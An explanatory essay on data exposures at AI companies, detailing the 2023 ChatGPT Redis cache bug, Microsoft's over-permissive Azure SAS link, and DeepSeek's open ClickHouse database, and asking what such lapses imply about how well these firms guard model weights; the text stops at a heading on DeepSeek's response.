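# Data exposures and security lapses at AI companies as evidence of operational rigor

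## What do AI companies have to guard, and what counts as a lapse?

AI companies hold a great deal of private material, from customers' conversations to the trained models themselves, and several of the best-known companies have exposed some of it through ordinary mistakes. In March 2023, a software bug let some users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, see the titles of other people's conversations, as OpenAI explained that week. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes how Wiz, a cloud-security firm, found in June 2023 that a link the researchers had put online gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. In early 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, but the public learned of it only in 2024, from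 a New York Times report that The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

None of these accounts describes the loss of a leading AI model. They are of wider interest because of what an outsider may infer from them. If a company leaves a database open to the internet, should the public trust it less with a model that could help someone attack a power grid? An incident in March 2026 raised this question directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had left draft web pages in a data store that anyone could search, and Fortune (2026) found among them a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. The draft described the model as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk.

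### What the companies hold

These holdings differ enormously in how much their exposure would harm people outside the company. Marketing drafts would do the least harm. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic's store held close to 3,000 files, including images, PDFs and details of a private event for chief executives. Journalists and competitors want such files, and nobody can make them secret again once they leak. But a launch plan loses most of its value as a secret on launch day anyway, and the harm from a leak falls almost entirely on the company that wrote it.

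User conversations and payment details matter more, because the people they concern had no say in how the company stored them. A fraudster wants the card details, while a blackmailer or a government interested in its critics might want the conversations. A bank can replace a card after a leak, but nobody can undo the exposure of what a person told a chatbot about an illness.

Companies also have to guard credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system. A credential is worth whatever it opens, so a key to a test server may be trivial while a key to a company's main storage may be very valuable to an intruder. Credentials are also the only item whose loss the owner can largely repair, by changing them. But the company has to know that a credential has been exposed, and changing it does nothing about files that someone has already copied.

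Competitors can study a program's source code, its human-readable text, to learn its design, and attackers can search it for flaws. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, days after the leak of the drafts. A company cannot recall code that others have copied, but it can fix the flaws and keep rewriting the program until the copy is out of date. The middle of this ranking is rough, because a single leaked conversation can ruin someone's life, while leaked product code may embarrass only its maker.

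Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, illustrates their value with the progress made between 2012 and 2023, when better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. This is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival who steals a year's worth of methods has in effect tripled its hardware. One of the report's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained this technique before it was published could have improved every language model they trained from then on, although the theft would not have given them a model to run.

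Such knowledge is hard to protect. It is spread across code, documents and the memories of staff, and participants in RAND's workshop said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Once it leaks, a company cannot take it back, though its value declines, sometimes within weeks, as other researchers discover the same thing independently. Both competitors and states want these secrets. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed cyber intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could acquire them.

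Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most important asset AI companies have to guard. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a copy is worth far more than the effort of stealing it. The weights are the product of all the data, methods and computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would only have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and know its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

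The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot monitor or shut off a copy on someone else's machines. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, added that the thief can strip out the safety training, the last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Nor can the developer make a stolen copy useless, as it could a stolen password by changing it. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and it cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

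Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that algorithmic secrets were a more urgent worry than weights at the time. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it, but that the methods then in development could be worth a tenfold increase in computing power, or more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree in part, since weights give a thief only one model and methods give the capacity to build many. But they add that stolen methods are useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply them. That seems a good reason to rank weights first when the measure is harm to outsiders, because stolen methods mostly help those who could already train a powerful model, while stolen weights help anyone who can get enough hardware to run them.

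Model weights rank highest only when the developer keeps them private. Some companies publish theirs, and RAND notes that guarding one copy of a public file has no point. Private weights also haven't always ranked so far above the other assets. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else obtained the company's latest technology, according to The Star, though less than two years later Anthropic was drafting its announcement of Mythos.

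### What counts as a lapse

A *data exposure* is private data left where outsiders can reach it, whether or not anyone takes it, like a box of personnel files left on the pavement overnight. A *breach* is an outsider's actual unauthorised entry into a system or access to data, like a burglar breaking into an office and reading the files. Official American usage is looser. The definition of *breach* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes cases in which an outsider "potentially accesses" personal information, so it would cover the box on the pavement. The distinction is useful for judging a company's care because an exposure is wholly the company's doing, while the extent of a breach also depends on the intruder.

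*Security lapse* is the wider term, for any avoidable failure to protect data or systems. It covers data left in the open and also a weakness that nobody had fixed before an attacker used it. People often disagree about which failures were avoidable. A company that runs its service on free software written by others will sometimes inherit a fault that reasonable checking would not have caught.

A breach does not always involve a lapse, because a capable intelligence service can get into a well-run company. Some losses happen without a break-in. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on the answers that another company's model gives to paying customers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI systems from theft, Brundage points out that distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful. A company that loses its lead this way has not necessarily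 been careless.

What an intruder can do after breaking into a network depends on how the network is divided. *Segmentation* means keeping systems apart so that access to one does not give access to another. *Lateral movement* is the intruder's progress from the first system entered to others. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, observed that companies had become fairly good at guarding the network perimeter, but many of their networks were still like open-plan offices inside. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends dividing networks into small protected groups, each with its own checks, to minimize the damage that can spread from one compromised machine.

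That advice assumes that breaches will happen. A *security mindset* is the habit of assuming that components will fail or come under attack, and designing the system as a whole to withstand it. An architect with this mindset expects that somebody will one day prop the front door open, and so puts the safe behind a second door.

*Operational rigor* is how reliably an organisation does its everyday protective work: limiting access, checking changes, heeding alarms and fixing causes. It depends more on routine than on design, and it includes checking when nothing seems wrong and repairing faults instead of working around them. On limiting access, NCSC's *Network security fundamentals* advises organisations in Britain to give people and systems only the access that their jobs require. Outsiders see hardly any of this work. They mostly see the failures, which is why so much argument about AI companies'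 security begins with an exposure.

### Two ways to read a lapse

One view is that carefulness is a trait of the whole company. The same executives set budgets and deadlines for the website and the training cluster, and engineers carry their habits between teams. If people on one team share storage links without checking what the links open, someone who works near the model weights is probably careless in similar ways. On this view, a lapse on any team, including the open database, should lower trust in the company's handling of a dangerous model.

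In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" and gave their most important secrets no better protection than ordinary business software gets. If he was right, these companies took no extra care with those secrets. He had worked at OpenAI, which gives his account some weight, but the company had fired him, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

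The rival reading, the stakes view, is that companies concentrate protection where the stakes are highest. On this view, a lapse in a low-stakes system is weak evidence about how well a company guards its model weights, and a company that secured its marketing drafts as tightly as its best model would be wasting money. Official guidance leans this way. NIST defines *adequate security* as security "commensurate with the risk and the magnitude of harm" that a loss would cause. A 2011 NIST guide, quoted in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, explains that organisations have finite resources, so they must weigh the cost of stopping each threat against their other needs.

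Brundage applies the same reasoning to AI. Strict security slows research, because fewer people can work with the models and fewer can discuss the methods, and no company can apply the strictest version everywhere. He would protect weights most heavily, partly because of their size. A leading model's weights fill terabytes and almost nobody, including researchers, needs to handle the file directly, so a data centre can limit the data that leaves it. User data would still get what he calls "normal security", enough to stop attackers who are not states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise think a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its algorithmic secrets only at the second.

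This is advice about what companies should do, and they may not follow it. The stakes view also depends on three assumptions that can fail. The first is that the company knows what it keeps where. A storage account set up for harmless public files is no longer low-stakes once someone has saved passwords in it. The second is that internal access controls work. The third is that the stakes guiding the company's spending resemble the public's. Brundage describes how a company could suffer a theft that never becomes public, which would harm its users and national security while the company lost neither money nor reputation. A firm that budgets by its own expected losses could rationally guard a customer database, whose exposure brings headlines and lawsuits, better than a file whose theft nobody would notice.

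If care runs through a whole company, firms with many small lapses should also have more large ones, from similar causes. If protection follows the stakes, lapses should cluster in the systems that matter least, and we could infer little from their number about the systems that matter most. Both views can be partly right, since a company can easily have some general level of care and still protect its weights better than its website. The open database would then still be evidence about the security of the weights, but weaker evidence than the company-wide view implies, and the remaining question is how much weaker.

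## How did ChatGPT show users one another's data in March 2023?

On Monday, 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users began reporting that they could see the titles of strangers' conversations in their accounts. The history feature stopped loading the same day, and the service went down for a time (Paganini, 2023). By Friday OpenAI had traced the problem to a bug in free software it used, and had found that the same bug might have shown some subscribers' payment details to other people. OpenAI published a step-by-step explanation of the incident. European regulators count such incidents as data breaches even when, as in this case, nobody has broken in.

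### How the fault worked

Large websites often keep copies of the data they need most in a cache, a store that is faster to read than their main database. OpenAI cached user information with Redis, an open-source program, and accessed it through redis-py, a Python code library.

Opening a new connection to the cache for every query also takes time, so redis-py keeps a connection pool, a set of open connections that all requests share. Each request takes a connection from the pool, sends its query to Redis, reads the reply and returns the connection. The next request to use that connection may well come from a different user.

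OpenAI's server also handled requests asynchronously, working on other people's requests while it waited for an answer to one. This lets one program serve many people. But the server can also cancel a request after sending a query to Redis but before reading the answer, for example because a time limit has run out.

Redis sends the answer anyway, and an ordinary Redis answer carries no label showing which command it belongs to. The library therefore assumes that the first answer to arrive belongs to the first command. In *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, a programmer's report of a similar fault three months earlier, ikonst (2022) compared sending a command to the touch-move rule in chess, because the program cannot take the command back.

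*Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open*, posted after the ChatGPT incident by a programmer using the name drago-balto, includes a short script that reproduces the fault. The script stores "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar. A relay between the script and Redis delays every message by 0.1 seconds in each direction. The script requests foo and cancels after 0.05 seconds, before any answer can arrive. It then sends other requests over the same connection.

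| Request | Correct answer | What the program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Get foo (cancelled) | foo | nothing |
| Get bar | bar | foo |
| Ping (a test that Redis is responding) | PONG | bar |
| Get foo | foo | PONG |

Suppose the first request comes from Alice, who is opening her account page, and the second from Ben, who opens his a moment later. The server requests Alice's details from Redis but cancels before reading them. The library returns the connection to the pool as if the exchange were complete, and Alice's details then arrive on it and stay unread. Ben's request uses the same connection to fetch his details but reads Alice's, because they arrived first. His own details arrive next and stay unread until another request uses the connection. One cancellation can therefore cause every later request on that connection to receive the previous request's answer, until something closes the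 connection.

Most such mix-ups did not show anyone a stranger's data, because a program that needs one type of response usually fails when it gets another. *Fix handling of CancelledError by async client*, a change proposed on GitHub, includes a simple case. The program cancels a ping and then checks whether an item exists, for which Redis returns a number. It reads the "PONG" left over from the ping instead, fails to convert it to a number and reports an error. OpenAI said that most of its own mix-ups also ended in a server error, and the user had to try again.

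The server accepted a wrong response only when it contained the kind of data requested, such as a list of conversation titles. That would happen mostly between users doing the same thing at about the same time. The match also made the harmful cases hard to detect automatically, because the data had the right form and the only error was that it belonged to another user.

The flaw in the library would have mattered much less if cancellations had stayed rare. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI inadvertently caused a spike in cancellations by changing its server. From then on, every connection had a small chance of returning someone else's data. OpenAI did not describe the change in its post-mortem.

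Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's data protection authority later fined OpenAI, puts more of the blame on the company's own systems. The authority attributed the incident to the configuration of the system that distributes traffic between users and the model, and to errors in a few lines of code. Elsewhere in the decision, it called the cause a bug in an open-source library. The two accounts are consistent if one describes the trigger and the other the underlying flaw, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the authority redacted part of its technical explanation.

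Both accounts reflect on OpenAI's operational rigor as well as the library's. Garante Privacy recorded that OpenAI received a user's report of the problem at 7:50 a.m., nearly seven hours after the change, and that the exposure lasted until about 10 a.m. Those nine hours were mostly night in California but covered the whole working day in Italy. Most mix-ups caused errors, and the cancellations had also jumped, so the server's records probably contained signs of trouble well before anyone wrote in.

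The danger of reusing an interrupted connection was known before the incident, although the exact bug may have been new, as OpenAI told the Italian authority. In December 2022, ikonst described the danger in a part of the library that ChatGPT's fault did not involve, and noted that developers had already reintroduced the problem twice after earlier fixes. Another participant in the discussion pointed to an example posted three years before.

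That discussion also helps explain why the problem kept coming back. During a clean-up, a contributor had removed code that closed a connection after an interruption. He argued that higher-level software, such as the pool, should decide whether a connection was still usable. His critics replied that the higher layers could not detect that a read had stopped halfway. An interrupted connection could therefore stay open because neither layer was handling it, and the contributor acknowledged that the library had too few tests to catch the mistake. The warning was public, but this does not show that OpenAI's engineers had seen it, and few companies could follow every discussion about every free library they use.

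### What other users could see

Besides conversation titles, a user might have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation if both users were active at about the same time. OpenAI gave a figure for the exposure of payment details, but not for titles or first messages. A title alone can be revealing because it describes what the conversation is about.

The other part concerned ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, which OpenAI had launched less than seven weeks earlier. OpenAI found that the bug might have exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. Pacific time. The Italian authority treated this 1.2% as the size of the whole incident, although OpenAI had never said that the exposure of chat titles was limited to subscribers.

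A subscriber who opened the "Manage my subscription" page during the window might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type and expiry date, and the last four digits of the card number. The bug also sent some subscription confirmation emails, which included the card type and last four digits, to the wrong people. OpenAI said that full card numbers were never exposed. It also said that both kinds of exposure might have affected a few people before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any such cases.

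OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was "extremely low". This is reasonable, because a stranger had to open a particular page or email at the wrong moment. But the estimate was the company's own, and an email stays in the recipient's inbox, where it can still be read after the company has fixed the fault.

OpenAI's post gave no total. Regulators later published national figures of 440 people potentially affected in Italy and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, 687 in South Korea.

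### The repair

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on the Monday, patched the bug and restored the service. It later recovered all but a few hours of chat history. As soon as it had identified the fault, it sent a patch to the maintainers of redis-py, the library that contained it. OpenAI wrote on 24 March that the bug had been fixed and had affected only the part of redis-py that works asynchronously with Redis Cluster, which spreads data across several copies of Redis.

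The first fix turned out to be too narrow. According to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2023-28858*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the first corrected versions of the library (4.3.6, 4.4.3 and 4.5.3) changed the behaviour only of pipelines, which are batches of commands that a program sends together. Commands sent singly were still vulnerable. drago-balto demonstrated this on version 4.5.3 with the foo and bar script, which uses one ordinary Redis server and no cluster. He also thought the test for the first fix had been unreliable because it depended on a slow remote server. His relay supplied the delay on any computer, so anyone could check.

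The remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2023-28859. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, attributes it to the incomplete fix for the first flaw. OpenCVE (2023) rates its severity at 6.5 out of 10, while the first flaw scored only 3.7, and lists versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as fixing it. GitHub's release note, *4.5.4*, is dated 29 March, five days after OpenAI announced the fix. The maintainers also turned drago-balto's script into an automatic test, so that a later code clean-up could not reintroduce the flaw unnoticed.

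Other companies that used the library were exposed to the flaw during those five days. ChatGPT's users may not have been, because OpenAI had done more than patch the library. Its most important change, made only after the exposure, was to check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. In the example above, the server would compare the record's owner, Alice, with the requester, Ben, and refuse to show the page. The check catches a wrong record whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of, whereas the patch removes only one. Someone with a security mindset would recommend such a check for any cache that holds many people's data.

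OpenAI also improved its logging so that it could detect such mix-ups and confirm that they had stopped, which suggests that they had been hard to detect in its earlier logs. It enlarged and strengthened its Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under extreme load. It used a program to check its logs and confirm that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several sources of data to work out whom to notify.

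### What the regulators did

Italy reacted first and most forcefully. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in response, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. News of the bug had prompted the authority to look at ChatGPT, but its objections went well beyond the bug. It said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about individuals.

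On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. These included privacy notices, ways to object to the use of data in training, and age checks. None concerned the cache. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again.

Garante Privacy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and announced the decision that December. Only €320,000 of the fine, about 2%, was for the March 2023 incident. Another €9 million was for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out a public information campaign that the authority had ordered.

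Even the €320,000 penalty was for failing to notify all the required regulators, not for the bug itself. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires a company to tell the relevant regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI told the Irish regulator on 23 March, within the limit. It was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the information on. The Italian authority replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU on the day of the incident, so it should have notified the regulator of every member state with affected users. The authority rated the infringement as minor because few Italians were involved, the data was ordinary, and OpenAI fixed the problem quickly and effectively.

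OpenAI told the authority that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had not expected ChatGPT to become a major consumer service. The authority did not accept this as an excuse for breaking privacy law, because a company has to match its resources to what it does. That reasoning could also apply to OpenAI's security, although the authority did not find that OpenAI had protected the data inadequately.

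OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision, including the fine. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that Ireland had jurisdiction over the case from that day. The Italian authority had argued that it could still punish infringements completed before then. The court disagreed because a judge would have to examine the substance of each infringement just to determine who could rule on it. OpenAI had earlier cited the same subsidiary as its reason for notifying only Dublin, but the Italian authority had rejected that explanation.

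The court did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it neither upheld nor rejected the finding on notification. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that the question now falls, at least in principle, to the Irish regulator, which in April 2023 had asked OpenAI about the incident. Garante Privacy has temporarily removed its decision from its website. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

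South Korea's penalty was far smaller, but its investigation bears more directly on how careful OpenAI had been. In July 2023 the country's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 3.6 million won, a little under $3,000, for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The commission also asked technical experts to review the cause. According to The Asia Business Daily, the commission concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures people generally expect, so it did not penalise the company for the security failure itself. It recommended that OpenAI inspect its systems and take steps to prevent another leak.

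This finding is better evidence than OpenAI's own assurances, since the commission had no reason to favor a foreign company it was about to fine. But the commission judged OpenAI against ordinary practice, a standard a company can meet without checking whose data its cache returns. People can therefore accept the commission's conclusion and still disagree about whether the bug reflects OpenAI's culture, because they differ over whether ordinary practice was enough for a company in OpenAI's position.

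## How did Microsoft and DeepSeek leave private data open to the internet?

The security firm Wiz discovered the exposures at Microsoft and DeepSeek, which were both much simpler than the ChatGPT leak. Microsoft's came from a download link that granted too much access, and DeepSeek's from a database without a password. As far as outsiders know, the software worked as its makers intended in both cases, but somebody had set it up incorrectly.

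### How one link opened a whole storage account

The Microsoft link belonged to robust-models-transfer, a project the company's AI researchers had published on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The project provided image-recognition code and instructions for downloading trained models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Azure keeps files in storage accounts. Each account has containers, which work much like folders, and an account key, a secret that gives full access to everything inside. An owner who only wants to share a few files can create a shared access signature (SAS) token instead of handing over the key. The token is a web link that states what its holder may do and is signed with the account key. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs* calls such links "pre-authorized URLs". Anyone who has the link can use it, because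 Azure does not check who they are.

Whoever creates a token chooses which files the link opens (the scope), what a visitor can do with them (the permissions), and when the link expires. Wiz found that the researchers had made all three settings far too permissive.

| Setting | Range of choices | Enough for a public download | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One file, one container or the whole account | The models | The whole account |
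| Permissions | Read-only up to full control | Read-only | Full control, including deleting and overwriting |
| Expiry | Any date, with no upper limit | A date near enough to prompt a review | 6 October 2051 |

The token's scope exposed private files because the account also held material unrelated to the project. Its permissions let any visitor delete or replace those files, and the link would not expire for decades. A token this broad gives practically the same access as the account key, and the researchers had posted this one on a public web page.

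In its account of the incident, Microsoft (2023) advised customers to let SAS links last an hour or less. The researchers' link was set to last thirty years. An hour is too short for a public download link, so one of Wiz's other suggestions, a separate storage account for files meant for outsiders, fits the case better. A link to that whole account would have exposed only models that were already public, although strangers could still have tampered with them.

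A token for a whole account also covers files that people add later. Neither company said when the private files were added, so the link may have been fairly harmless when the researchers published it. Anyone who later saved a backup there would have had little reason to suspect that it would be public.

### Why administrators could not see the token

The account looked private to an administrator, and nothing in Azure showed that a link to all of it was on a public web page.

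Azure has no list of these tokens for an administrator to check, because the user's own computer signs them. The user picks the three settings on a web page, and the browser then downloads the account key from Azure and uses it to sign the token. The browser doesn't report to Azure what it signed. Azure can still accept the token because it can verify the signature with the key, much as a bank can pay a signed cheque without knowing in advance that its customer had written it.

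Wiz concluded that an administrator cannot know that such a token exists or where it has spread. Trend Micro, another security company, similarly says in its guidance *Shared access signature tokens expire within an hour* that customers cannot check the tokens' expiry dates through Azure's management console or command-line tool.

An administrator could still have detected use of the link, because Azure can log requests to a storage account along with the permissions of the token behind each one. But administrators have to turn on logging separately for each account, the logs of a busy account can be expensive, and unused tokens don't appear in them.

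Tokens are also awkward to cancel. The researchers used an account SAS, which can be cancelled only by replacing the account key, and this disables every other link signed with that key. After the incident, Microsoft advised customers to tie their tokens to a stored access policy, a set of rules on Azure's side that an administrator can withdraw later. However, Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* states that these policies do not work with an account SAS, so a customer who wanted that protection would have to choose another type of token. One alternative, the user delegation SAS, relies on the creator's login instead of the account key and lasts at most seven days. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* recommends it where possible because account keys are easier to compromise.

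Wiz called account SAS tokens unsafe for sharing files with outsiders and blamed the lack of monitoring. Microsoft replied that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability, and that customers should create and manage tokens properly, as they would any other secret. Microsoft is right that the feature worked as documented, but its own researchers got all three settings wrong even though they could get advice on using it more easily than almost any customer.

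The same mistake also appeared outside that research project. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes over-permissive SAS tokens in the distribution channels for PC Manager, a Microsoft program. Attackers could have used them to replace the genuine software with their own. Since the mistake turned up in unrelated places at the company that makes SAS tokens, their design is probably partly to blame.

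### Three years in public

The researchers first put the link on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, somebody extended the expiry date to 6 October 2051.

The signature made with the account key covers the expiry date, so nobody can extend a token by editing the date in the link. Somebody had to generate a new token, and could have reconsidered its scope and permissions then. Microsoft did not explain the renewal, so any reason is a guess, but the timing suggests that the download had stopped working and that whoever repaired it wanted to be sure it never stopped again. If so, they gave up the expiry date, the one safeguard that had worked, because it was inconvenient.

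Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage and reported it to Microsoft's security response team on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June and put a new link on GitHub on 7 July. The original link had been public for nearly three years. Microsoft finished investigating the possible impact on 16 August, and both companies published their accounts on 18 September. Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, said that finding and using the link would have taken no deep technical expertise, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*.

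Microsoft had detected the link before Wiz did. The company said it regularly rescans the full history of its own and its affiliates' public code projects for exposed secrets. The scanner had flagged this link, but the finding was "incorrectly marked as a false positive", meaning a false alarm.

Any company with thousands of engineers will sometimes publish a bad link, which is why Microsoft had a scanner. The scanner caught this one, but Microsoft failed to act on the result. That failure reveals more about the company's operational rigor than any other error in the case.

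Microsoft left out details needed to judge how serious this lapse was. It did not say when the scanner found the link, so the warning could have come years before Wiz's report or only days before. It also did not say whether a person or a program dismissed the finding. A person might have dismissed it because the link plainly belonged to a public download page. But Microsoft wrote that it had fixed the "root cause issue" and confirmed that the system now properly reports tokens that grant too much access, which sounds more like a software fault. Individuals would be less to blame for a software fault, but it could also have hidden other links, and Microsoft did not say whether it had looked for any.

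The admission also counts in Microsoft's favour. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the missed alarm otherwise, and the alarm shows that the company had a scanner in place.

Microsoft also improved a separate check. GitHub scans changes to public code for exposed secrets, and Microsoft supplies the part that looks for SAS tokens. It already flagged links to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft expanded it to flag any token with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future. The new rule can catch a dangerous link before anyone puts private files behind it, which would have helped here if the backups were in fact added later.

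### Two accounts of what the link exposed

Wiz reported 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. It found that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft described the material as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. It said the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk.

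These descriptions of the messages are compatible. The 359 employees are presumably the two owners of the backups and everyone they had chatted with. Wiz counted everyone whose messages were exposed, while Microsoft counted only the owners of the backups, so each company used the number that suited its purpose.

Wiz's and Microsoft's accounts are harder to reconcile on how much data was exposed. Wiz reported 38 terabytes and presented the workstation backups as only part of that total. Microsoft gave no total and wrote that the exposed information was unique to two former employees and their workstations, but two workstation profiles would not normally fill 38 terabytes. Neither company published a breakdown showing what the rest was.

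It is also unclear whether the passwords in the backups worked while they were exposed. Companies normally close people's accounts when they leave, so Microsoft's statement that no other service was at risk could be true even though the backups contained passwords to its services. But Microsoft called the two employees "former" in September 2023 without saying when they had left. If either still worked there for part of the three years, the passwords may have worked then. Wiz did not report trying any of them. An intruder can use exposed credentials like these to get further into a company, so whether they worked matters more than the embarrassment of the messages.

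The largest gap concerns the risk to people outside Microsoft. Because the token allowed full control, a stranger could have replaced the model files that the project offered for download with versions containing malicious code. Wiz explained that the files used pickle, a Python format for saving data. Loading a pickle file can also run code contained in it. If a researcher had followed the instructions on Microsoft's page and loaded an altered file, the attacker's code would have run on the researcher's computer. The researcher would have had no obvious reason for suspicion, since both the page and the storage account belonged to Microsoft.

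Wiz did not claim that anyone had done this. But Microsoft's post does not mention the danger or whether the company checked the model files for changes. Its assurances cover customers and internal services, but not a university researcher who downloaded a free model.

A Microsoft spokesperson gave TechTarget a broader assurance, that the investigation "did not identify any other unintended access" beyond Wiz's own. If nobody else got in, nobody tampered with the models either. The strength of that assurance depends on Microsoft's records. According to Wiz, Azure by default keeps summary figures on a storage account's use for up to 93 days, and it keeps detailed logs only if someone turns them on. The link was public for more than a thousand days. Microsoft did not say how far back its records went, so its finding is reassuring about the last few months but may be weak evidence about 2020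 or 2021.

### How Wiz found DeepSeek's database

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its chatbot rose to the top of Apple's download charts and its low costs set off a sharp fall in American technology shares. Wiz checked how well DeepSeek had protected its publicly accessible systems and published the result on 29 January.

The researchers started by listing DeepSeek's subdomains, the addresses that a company runs under its main web address. Most of the 30 or so they found looked harmless, including the chatbot, a status page and instructions for programmers. They then checked which ports were open. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections, and ordinary web pages use ports 80 and 443. Two of the subdomains, one beginning with "dev" and the other with "oauth2callback", also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000.

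These ports led to a ClickHouse database. ClickHouse is a free program for searching very large amounts of data quickly, and companies often use it to store logs, which are records of what their software does. The database had no password. Visitors could open a page at an address ending in "/play" in an ordinary browser, type a query and read the results. Wiz listed the tables and noticed one named log_stream.

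That table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. They contained chat messages and API keys (credentials that let a program use a service) in plain text. They also contained details of DeepSeek's internal systems, including its directory structure and which service had produced each entry. A single request can produce many entries, so the count doesn't show how many conversations were exposed. Wiz did not estimate how many users were affected.

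The whole search took minutes. HotHardware's *DeepSeek AI Stumbles As Sensitive User Data Is Exposed To The Web* pointed out that no page on DeepSeek's site linked to the database, so a casual visitor would not have found it. That gave very little protection, because an attacker would check a well-known company's addresses for open ports among the first things they did.

A second weakness was that DeepSeek's logs contained working keys and the full text of users' conversations. Engineers need records of errors and response times, but they seldom need this data. If DeepSeek had removed it before storing the logs, the open database would have revealed much less.

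### What Wiz saw and what it inferred

Wiz's post combines what its researchers observed with warnings about what an attacker might have done, and some news reports gave both equal weight. The researchers saw that the database was open, that the browser page ran their queries, and that the logs contained chats and keys. Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz said the prompts it saw were in Chinese, so the researchers must have read at least some of the entries.

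Wiz also wrote that an outsider could take full control of the database. This is a reasonable conclusion because the page accepted any query without a password, but the researchers did not try to change or delete anything. They said they ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there.

In its most serious warnings, Wiz suggested that an attacker might have copied passwords and proprietary information using a ClickHouse command that reads files from the server. Wiz acknowledged that this depended on DeepSeek's configuration, and did not test it. It also raised the possibility of "privilege escalation", in which an intruder uses limited access to gain wider powers over other systems. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether either attack would have worked. Wiz reported no sign that the database held model weights, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models anyway.

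It is also uncertain whether anyone else found the database. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters, as quoted by HotHardware, that it was so simple to find that "we believe we're not the only ones who found it". He inferred this from how easy the search was, and Wiz had no access to records of other visitors. The inference is plausible, given how many people were looking at DeepSeek that month.

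### DeepSeek's response

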